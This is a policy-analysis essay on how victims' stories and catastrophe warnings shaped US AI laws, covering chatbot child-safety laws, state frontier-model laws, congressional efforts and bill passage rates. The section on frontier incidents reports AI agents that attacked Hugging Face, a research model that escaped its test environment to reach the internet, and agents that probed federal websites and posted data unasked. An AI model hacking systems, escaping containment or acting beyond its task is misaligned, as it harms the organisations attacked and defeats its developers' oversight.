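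A unanimous vote can hide a lot of bargaining, because companies that can't defeat a child-safety bill in public can try to change it before the vote. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in negotiations over Adam's Law. Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the law's requirements. OpenAI supported the final bill, but in a letter to Newsom it still defended chatbot memory, which the law restricts for children, as "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers.

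Child-safety framing is also much less effective in Congress. The online child-safety rules that the Senate passed almost unanimously in 2024 stalled in the House. At the hearing, Amy Klobuchar complained that bipartisan bills "just stall out". House leaders can stop a bill without holding a vote, so no member has to oppose it publicly.

### What happened with laws named after crime victims

Legislatures named criminal laws after victims long before ChatGPT. New Jersey passed Megan's Law about three months after a neighbour murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in 1994. The law requires authorities to tell residents about some convicted sex offenders living nearby. In 2008 the criminologist Kristen Zgoba and her colleagues found no sign that it had reduced new sex offences, and doubted that its benefits justified its rising cost.

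The same year, Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller described America's AMBER Alerts, named after a murdered nine-year-old, as "crime control theater", meaning a measure that appears to address a terrible crime but does little to prevent it. The alerts were inspired by rare abductions in which a stranger murders a child, but they seldom save children in such cases, partly because the abductor usually kills within hours.

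These studies give some reason to worry about AI laws that follow a famous death. The case that prompts a law may be unusual, and a law named after a child is awkward to repeal. The choice of victim can also be unfair. In a 2017 study of American laws named after crime victims, Teresa Kulig and Francis Cullen found that the victims were overwhelmingly white, although Black Americans are more likely to be murdered. To campaign, a family also needs time, confidence and often a lawyer, and Garcia is a lawyer herself.

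Megan's Law is an imperfect comparison for chatbot laws. Few people lobby for sex offenders, so legislators had little reason to ask whether Megan's Law was too broad, whereas technology companies can defend themselves and did. A chatbot law may therefore be less likely to overreach than a criminal law named after a victim, and more likely to be too weak.

Supporters can also reply that they have evidence beyond the deaths. Torney told senators that Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine had tested Meta's chatbot with accounts posing as teenagers. Only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help, even when the messages contained obvious references to suicide. Common Sense Media was campaigning for a law, so independent tests would be useful, but a failure rate is a better basis for a safety rule than a single tragedy.

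### Parents who backed frontier bills

On 12 December 2025, more than 150 New York parents asked Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI models, without changes. Some had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media. In their letter, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, the parents argued that social media companies had concealed harm to children and that AI companies could likewise conceal dangerous test results. They also noted that companies were already building frontier models into products that minors use.

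The letter overstated what the bill would do for children. It listed a model that encourages self-harm in minors alongside one that helps make biological weapons, and called both catastrophic failures that would stop a release. But the bill's threshold for critical harm was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that contributed to one teenager's death wouldn't have met it.

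Two advocacy groups, The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether, organised the letter. That doesn't make the signatures insincere, since letters with 150 signatures usually have an organiser, but it makes the letter weak evidence that parents' concern spread spontaneously from child safety to catastrophic risk. Hochul signed the bill that month after securing changes, so the law differed from the one the parents had asked for.

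In February 2026, Jennie DeSerio and eight other parents whose children had died or suffered harm sent a second letter, about Utah's HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish risk assessments and child-protection plans. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*, identifies the group behind the letter as ParentsRISE!, which campaigns for online safety. "The risks posed by AI are not hypothetical," the parents wrote. DeSerio's son Mason had died in 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about suicide, so her case involved a recommendation algorithm rather than a chatbot.

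The Utah letter is better evidence that bereaved parents want frontier rules, because all the signatories had personal experience and the bill dealt directly with children. It also shows the limits of their influence. The White House had already opposed the bill, and House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News that it "went well beyond protecting kids". Legislators who defer to parents on chatbots may not do so on national security.

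The two causes overlap even apart from the letter-writers' efforts. At the Senate hearing, Doe asked for outside certification of AI products before release, and Raine complained that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week. People worried about catastrophe ask for much the same things. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* described growing common ground between the two camps after the hearing.

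### OpenAI and the California ballot measure

Common Sense Media also worked with OpenAI, which it had been fighting. In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. Common Sense Media then prepared to put stricter rules to voters, and OpenAI prepared a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Each measure included a clause under which the one with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one by winning more votes.

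On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have amended the state constitution. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new text, which required age checks and parental controls and banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media had just lost a bill to a veto, so it had a practical reason to settle with a powerful opponent.

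Other advocates objected. Two groups told LAist that the measure would shield companies from accountability, and in March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw it. They said its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies shouldn't write the rules for harms they had caused. These objections were more serious because the measure would amend California's constitution, which legislators can't change without voter approval.

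By then the partners had put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature, according to the encyclopedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse its policy priorities. Some later learned from the *San Francisco Standard* that OpenAI was the coalition's sole funder, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI*. At least two groups withdrew, Futurism reported. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing signed in January, does describe the coalition as sponsored by OpenAI, but a small charity that gets an email about protecting children is unlikely to search campaign-finance records before it replies.

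It is hard to tell what OpenAI gained. Adam's Law went well beyond the company's original measure, which suggests that the advocates did fairly well. But it also made private lawsuits harder than under SB 243, as critics of the ballot measure had feared. Forlini's source wouldn't say which points had caused the most argument, so the change to lawsuits could have come from OpenAI, another company or the legislators.

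### The cost to families and the question of donors

Campaigning is hard on grieving people. DeSerio has travelled the country since 2022, repeating her story to legislators who often sided with the industry, and she told Deseret News that she still cries every day. Durbin apologised to the September witnesses for making them relive their losses. Doe said her appearance would be worth it if it saved one life, and parents like her should not be discouraged from testifying. But when legislators wait for that testimony before acting, they leave much of the work of regulation to people the system has already failed.

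Garcia and the Raines had their own reasons to sue. Some critics suspect that donors who fear human extinction are using these families to win laws on frontier models. Campaigners with that fear do see an opportunity, as the message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* show, and Encode works on both deepfakes and frontier models. Neither fact shows that such donors recruited the parents or wrote their testimony.

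OpenAI has made a related accusation, that competitors may be funding its critics. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary accuses the groups of dodging questions about "who is really funding them". The groups deny the allegation. OpenAI suspected Elon Musk partly because one group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, which its elderly owners said they had named after the street. O'Leary is also the OpenAI contact on the January filing for the coalition whose backer the child-safety groups hadn't known about.

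## What laws have warnings of catastrophe produced?

Some bereaved parents wrote letters supporting frontier AI bills, but nobody could testify about an AI catastrophe because none had happened. Three states passed frontier AI laws anyway: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. All three are milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

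### The bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely (a "kill switch"). The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of frontier rules, notes that the bill would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power.

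If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. Even for the cheapest model the bill covered, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million.

The bill's findings warned that future AI might help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but cited no incident. Google and Meta argued that the testing rules would slow companies down and discourage them from sharing code, KQED reported. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The bill passed, but several California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it.

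Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He said it could therefore miss smaller but equally dangerous models and give the public a false sense of security. This objection can't fully explain the veto, because the law he signed exactly a year later also selects models by computing power.

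California legislators passed several narrower AI bills in the same session, including ones on election deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. A bill against discriminatory AI in housing, health care and other fields failed, even though such discrimination was already happening. KQED reports that nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it, including an insurer and a dating app. The number of businesses a bill would burden may therefore have mattered as much as whether the harm it addressed had already occurred.

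### What California and New York gave up

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI from a group of experts, who published it in June 2025. They recommended transparency, partly because tobacco and oil companies had known about the harm from their products long before the public did. Wiener based SB 53 on the same idea. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must report on each new frontier model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

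SB 53 does not require a kill switch or impose a general duty of reasonable care. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. Developers must instead disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, dropped outside audits from the bill after fierce opposition. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's wording, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the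 penalties by 90%. They also broadened the law slightly by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50.

Both laws mostly turn existing promises into legal duties. Twenty leading companies had signed safety commitments connected with a May 2024 summit in Seoul, and Anthropic published its own model for transparency laws while the states were debating their bills. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that those resembling industry practice passed. A legal duty still prevents a company from quietly abandoning its framework when a competitor gets ahead. The penalties are small, though, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

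### What Illinois added

Illinois legislators abandoned a bill that combined frontier AI and child-safety duties, then passed a separate frontier AI bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and unanimously in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. This table compares it with the earlier bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
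|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
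| Kill switch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The yearly audit is the main addition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors must be competent and pass checks for conflicts of interest, and that their reports must be published. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, so the Illinois audits would continue if Congress passed a weaker standard without displacing state law.

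An audit can show whether a developer follows the framework it wrote, but a developer that sets a high threshold for dangerous capabilities could pass every year. Still, Illinois requires more outside checking of frontier models than California does. California's Adam's Law will require outside audits of companion chatbots from 2029, but the state's SB 53 requires none for models that might help somebody build a biological weapon.

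When he signed the bill, Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation, but that many of them are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill was easier to defend than SB 1047 had been because it was modeled on laws in two other states, so the largest developers already had to meet most of its requirements. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take the same approach.

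The European Union legislated earlier. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and regulators can also designate smaller models. Its rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state frontier laws do not. European legislators added these duties because ChatGPT appeared while they were negotiating the Act, not because of an accident.

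### Frontier risk gets its own incidents

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a restricted group of users. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The White House reacted without waiting for an attack. According to CSIS, officials who had opposed regulation briefly considered requiring a government review before companies released such models. The executive order that President Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. That month the government also used export controls to bar people who weren't US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

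Later incidents involved actual break-ins. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work and strengthened its security. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported in September that these improvements had not stopped a research model from gaining limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) attributes the escape to a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.

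OpenAI was also reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data and posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked them to do. The information was already public. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site.

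These events largely fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They also made one part of the old warning concrete, since SB 53 already listed a model evading its developer's control among its catastrophic scenarios. But the known harm was far below the threshold in any frontier AI law, and because the victims were mainly organisations, there was no grieving relative to hold up a photograph, as Maria Raine had done.

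### Did members of Congress cite them?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the summer's first major federal proposal on 4 June, before the break-ins. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, using the states' casualty and damage thresholds, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan said the threats from AI "are here and growing by the day", but neither sponsor named an incident in the statements reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

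The draft would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, called preemption a "generational mistake". The two representatives kept the safety frameworks and the three-year preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. That bill also predates the September disclosures, but they gave its sponsors a new reason to promote it.

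By September legislators were citing the incidents. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had written the GUARD Act on chatbots and children, asked for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage such systems could do. They had introduced the bill the year before, so the incidents gave them a better argument for an existing proposal.

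The kill switch requirement, which had helped defeat SB 1047, also returned. CSIS, whose comparison runs to June, found no such requirement in the newer state frontier bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. But in September Representative Ted Lieu was urging colleagues to support a bipartisan bill that would require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The idea was easier to defend after agents had escaped from a test environment.

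John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a stronger measure with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that it would require companies to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court, and states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Rozen says that both the hacking incidents and warnings from researchers who had left AI companies put pressure on Congress, so their effects are hard to separate. Cruz described the bill as a response to biological and nuclear threats, neither of which the agents had posed.

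By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the parties had no agreement and that his committee couldn't take up a bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). He had also cancelled an earlier committee session on AI to focus on child safety (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

That same day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass another bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. Andy Kim, another Democrat, cited the companies' recent disclosures in support of the bill. Cruz blocked it,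 saying that it gave the board and the department too much authority and that a federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) also reports that Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said senators should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" happened before the election. Otherwise, he said, they could take up the subject after the election. Schatz was arguing for regulation, but he didn't treat the break-ins as a reason to cancel the recess.

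### Why the incidents didn't produce a federal law

Industry opposition explains less of the lack of a law here than it did in 2024. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes politicians resisting executives' warnings, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. The main obstacles were in the government. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. The House was also about to leave for six weeks. In Kingdon's terms, there was now a problem and several possible solutions, but the people who controlled the agenda didn't want a law.

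Preemption made agreement even harder. On 16 September a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition also insisted that states keep the right to go further. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies both signed the letter. Cruz wanted a federal bill partly to limit state laws. Both sides could accept that the break-ins were alarming and still disagree about preemption.

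The incidents did affect a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and board oversight. They also promised to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which plainly reflects that summer's incidents.

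Trump compared the accord to a constitution, but it leaves the companies responsible for their own safety and sets no legal penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an invitation to "police yourselves". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Frontier companies had made voluntary promises in Seoul before states made similar ones compulsory, so the accord could become a first draft of legislation. It could also give members of Congress a reason to delay legislating. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

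### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, but *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI probably decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters support frontier regulation.

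The change of control still matters because Johnson and Cruz will no longer be able to block votes on bills simply by running the House and the Commerce Committee. Lieu had already proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to his party's leaders in case they won the House. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes replacing state laws with a weak federal standard. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which could reveal more about the incidents than the companies have chosen to disclose.

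Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than it was before the vote. A bill would still need 60 votes to pass the Senate in most cases, and Trump could veto it. State legislatures face neither obstacle. Most had finished their 2026 sessions before the September disclosures, so their first full chance to respond also comes in January.

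## Did harm stories produce laws faster?

Several concrete harm stories led to legal changes much sooner than the extinction statement did. This table counts the days from the event people usually treat as the trigger to the day a rule passed, was signed or took effect. Figures marked "about" start from an approximate date.

| Starting event | Legal result | Days | What the rule did |
|---|---|---|---|
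| Fake Biden call, 21 January 2024 | FCC ruling, 8 February 2024 | 18 | Interpreted a word in a 1991 law |
| Korean regulator's urgent meeting, 28 August 2024 | Amendment passed, 26 September 2024 | 29 | Extended existing offences |
| Grok images, 31 December 2025 | UK offence in force, 6 February 2026 | 37 | Activated an offence already passed |
| Megan Garcia's suit, October 2024 | SB 243 signed, 13 October 2025 | about 360 | Required notices and a crisis protocol |
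| The Raines' suit, late August 2025 | Adam's Law signed, 10 September 2026 | about 380 | Required time limits, risk assessments and audits |
| School deepfakes, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act signed, 19 May 2025 | about 580 | Created crimes and a removal duty |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | SB 53 signed, 29 September 2025 | 853 | Required safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Taylor Swift deepfakes, January 2024 | DEFIANCE Act, still not law | over 1,000 | Would let victims sue |

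None of the three responses that took less than six weeks put a new duty on AI companies, whereas the laws that took a year or more all regulated companies. A law may therefore pass quickly because it requires little, so a fair comparison of speed should use laws that are similarly demanding.

California's SB 243 and SB 53 allow a fairly close comparison, because the same legislature passed both in the same session and both put light duties on AI companies. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* shows that SB 53, the frontier law, was signed two weeks before SB 243, the chatbot law that Garcia had testified for. SB 53 had no victim's story behind it, but it did have a head start, because Scott Wiener had already spent a year on SB 1047.

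### Moving the start and the finish

The federal law on sexual deepfakes came about 19 months after the school cases, but almost seven and a half years after Reddit users began posting such deepfakes in December 2017. Congress knew about the technology by 2018, when, according to Ballotpedia, US senators considered three bills mentioning deepfakes. Counting from 2023 leaves out the years when there were victims but no federal law, and those years are the best evidence against the claim that harm stories produce laws faster.

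An earlier starting date would make warnings look slower too, because people had warned about AI catastrophe for decades before May 2023. For most of that time, however, there were no frontier models to regulate.

The date of the first bill is a less arbitrary starting point, because it shows when a legislator was ready to act. Counted from that date, the frontier law took less time than the federal deepfake law. Joseph Morelle introduced his bill on sexual deepfakes two years before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. Wiener introduced SB 1047 just under 20 months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The chatbot bill SB 243 took only nine months.

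The result also depends on whether the count stops when a bill passes or when it is signed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, 15 months after the extinction statement. If Newsom had signed it, the warning would have produced a law sooner than the school cases did. Comparing Congress with California is also unfair, because California legislates much more often. California passed a law on sexual deepfakes in 2019, about 22 months after they appeared, and SB 53 came 28 months after the statement, so the difference within the state was about half a year.

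### How often bills pass

Passage rates can be calculated without choosing a starting date, but they vary with who counts the bills. The best-known figure for 2025 comes from MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), which found in August that 68 of 301 deepfake bills had become law. MultiState also gives 68 as the number of laws on sexual deepfakes alone, which is probably a mistake, since Ballotpedia had counted 64 deepfake laws by 10 July, including 42 on sexual deepfakes and eight on political ones.

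| Period | Subject of state bills | Introduced | Enacted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All AI | 191 | 14 | 7% | *Local US officials' views* |
| 2024 | All AI | 634 | 99 | 16% | MultiState |
| 2025 | All AI | 1,208 | 144 | 12% | MultiState |
| 2025, to August | Deepfakes | 301 | 68 | 23% | MultiState |
| 2025, to August | Government use of AI | 64 | 13 | 20% | MultiState |
| 2025, to August | AI in health care | 83 | 9 | 11% | MultiState |
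| 2025 | Chatbots | about 9 | 4 | about 45% | Gluck and colleagues |
| 2025 | Frontier models | about 7 | 2 | about 30% | Gluck and colleagues |
| 2025 | AI in employment | about 23 | 0 | 0% | Gluck and colleagues |
| 2026, to July | Companion chatbots | over 100 | 14 | under 14% | Brennen |
| 2026, to July | Frontier models | a handful | 1 | unclear | Brennen |

The 2023 figures come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), and the yearly totals for 2024 and 2025 come from MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. For 2024, MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* counts 29 laws on sexual deepfakes in 22 states, but a passage rate can't be calculated without the number of failed bills. The 2026 frontier row includes the Illinois bill, which the governor signed a few days later.

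Deepfake bills were clearly more likely than most AI bills to become law. Fewer than 11% of all AI bills had become law by August 2025, so the rate for bills on other subjects was about 6% at most. By the end of the year, after California's autumn signings, that rate had risen to perhaps 8 or 9%.

But bills about the government's own use of AI passed almost as often as deepfake bills, though a victim's story rarely prompts them. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger pattern in 386 bills from 2025. Of the three groups it sorted them into, bills on responsible governance passed most often, at 38.6%, and bills to protect individuals passed least often. Legislators seem willing to pass AI bills that nobody strongly opposes, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

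Frontier bills also passed at a higher rate than the small number of laws suggests. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect industry, and its percentages imply that about seven were frontier bills. Two of these, California's and New York's, became law. One more veto would have halved the passage rate, but there were few frontier laws in 2025 as much because few legislators proposed them as because bills failed.

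These figures come from trackers that define an AI bill differently. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* counts only 125 deepfake bills introduced in 2025 and puts the enactment rate for regulatory deepfake bills since 2019 at about 8%. It also wrongly lists the DEFIANCE Act as law. Denford and colleagues' earlier analysis of 2025 bills found that none on sexual deepfakes or child abuse images had passed, while MultiState and Ballotpedia were counting dozens that had. Comparing subjects within one tracker is therefore more reliable than comparing figures from different trackers.

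### Easy to write and cheap to obey

Deepfake bills might pass often because their victims move legislators, or because the bills are easy to draft. CAID describes the usual way to draft them as "identify a victim, define the harmful act, attach a penalty" and then refer to existing criminal law, and only the first of these steps requires a victim. MultiState likewise links the states' speed on sexual deepfakes to the fact that most already had intimate-image laws they could amend.

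Legislators may also save time by copying each other. In early 2024 a lobbyist for the software industry group BSA said much of the language in deepfake bills was similar across states, according to PYMNTS's *State-Level AI Legislation Balloons Amid Rise of Deepfakes*. But *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's 2025 dissertation, compared the texts of over 600 state AI bills and found little reuse of text across both states and sessions. Legislators often reintroduced their own state's earlier bills. Deepfake bills may be an exception, since many states had similar statutes to amend.

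Most state AI laws also give AI companies little reason to lobby against them. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 110 of the 136 laws enacted by November put no duty on private companies that develop or use AI. Many of these laws punish people who misuse AI tools, and others bind only the government.

Newsom's decisions on four California bills, all made in just over a year, help separate the effect of a victim's story from the effect of cost.

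| | Lighter duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' stories behind the bill | SB 243, chatbots: signed | AB 1064, chatbots: vetoed |
| Warnings behind the bill | SB 53, frontier models: signed | SB 1047, frontier models: vetoed |

Newsom signed the bills with lighter duties and vetoed those with heavier ones, whether or not there was a victim. Four decisions by one governor can't establish a general rule, and they don't show what influenced the legislature, which passed all four bills. They do suggest that a victim's story was not enough to get Newsom to sign a bill he thought went too far.

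Two stronger laws followed in 2026. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that the company also endorsed the Illinois frontier bill after opposing similar ones. Weaker opposition may therefore explain both laws. But stories can also weaken opposition. A company defending a lawsuit over a teenager's death has good reason to avoid publicly opposing a bill named after him. If that influenced OpenAI, the story helped Adam's Law pass by changing the company's lobbying, and the two explanations are compatible. OpenAI had no such reason to support the Illinois bill.

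### Harms with victims but few laws

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The story became national news that June. Yet Curl and Rozenshtein describe Massachusetts as one of the few states that restrict police use of the technology, although some cities have banned all government use. By contrast, nearly all states prohibit sexual deepfakes.

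Two differences could explain why a clear case with a sympathetic victim was not enough. Face recognition is useful to the police, who have influence in every legislature, whereas nobody defends fake nudes of schoolgirls. A man the police have arrested may also get less sympathy than a child, even when he is innocent.

The campaign against biased hiring software also has a named plaintiff, Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) found that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination introduced in 2025 had failed. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such protection in 2026, when Colorado scaled back its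 law.

Discrimination bills have probably struggled to pass partly because they would burden many businesses, as with California's failed bill of 2024. They are also hard to write. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and a system can't satisfy many of them at the same time. Brennen and colleagues also give a partisan reason, which is the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes.

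Narrower rules on automated decisions did better. Hayden counted 24 laws on high-risk automated decisions between 2023 and 2025, compared with ten on chatbots, though some of the 24 bind only government agencies. In the first half of 2026, states enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. A narrow bill can apparently pass even when it restricts a rich industry and no single patient's case is as well known as Adam Raine's.

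### The incidents that people forget

Most incidents in the table of delays are remembered because a law followed, so the table mostly leaves out incidents that weren't followed by one.

News broke in spring 2023 that a Belgian man had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, but no American state passed a companion chatbot law until New York did in 2025. Williams's arrest led to few state laws, and neither the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 nor the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents had produced a federal law by early December 2026. Including such cases would make the average delay much longer, and for some incidents the delay would have no end date.

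The legislative calendar can also make it look as if harm stories prompted bills when they didn't. PYMNTS reported in February 2024 that lawmakers had introduced more than half of that session's 407 AI bills in January. The Biden call and the Swift deepfakes both happened in the second half of that month. But many legislatures convene in January, so a burst of bills would have been likely then without either event.

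The spread of the technology is another possible cause. Among states whose sessions follow the calendar year, CAID found one deepfake bill in 2022 and 59 in 2023. Most of those sessions had ended before the school cases of October 2023. CAID connects the rise with the release of cheap tools for making images and cloning voices. These tools worried legislators and created more victims, so laws and harm stories could increase together without the stories causing the laws.

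### What predicts that a bill will pass

Kim's dissertation used a statistical model to identify which bills became law. Bills were significantly more likely to pass if their sponsor was on the same political side as both the legislature and the governor. Bills with more co-sponsors were also more likely to pass, as were bills in states with a larger technology workforce or a more capable legislature. States with larger economies and more educated populations were less likely to pass a given bill, possibly because more groups there have an interest in the outcome.

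Ballotpedia's deepfake figures fit Kim's result on co-sponsors. By 10 July 2025, 28% of deepfake bills with sponsors from both parties had become law, compared with 16% of those with only Republican sponsors and 11% of those with only Democratic sponsors. Sponsors may also find it easier to attract the other party to a bill that was going to pass anyway.

Denford and colleagues looked for combinations of state characteristics associated with failure to pass AI bills. The strongest was a weak business environment, which they think leaves legislators with less expert help and less pressure to act. They also found that richer states had higher failure rates. As one possible explanation, they speculate that powerful technology companies in those states can stall bills.

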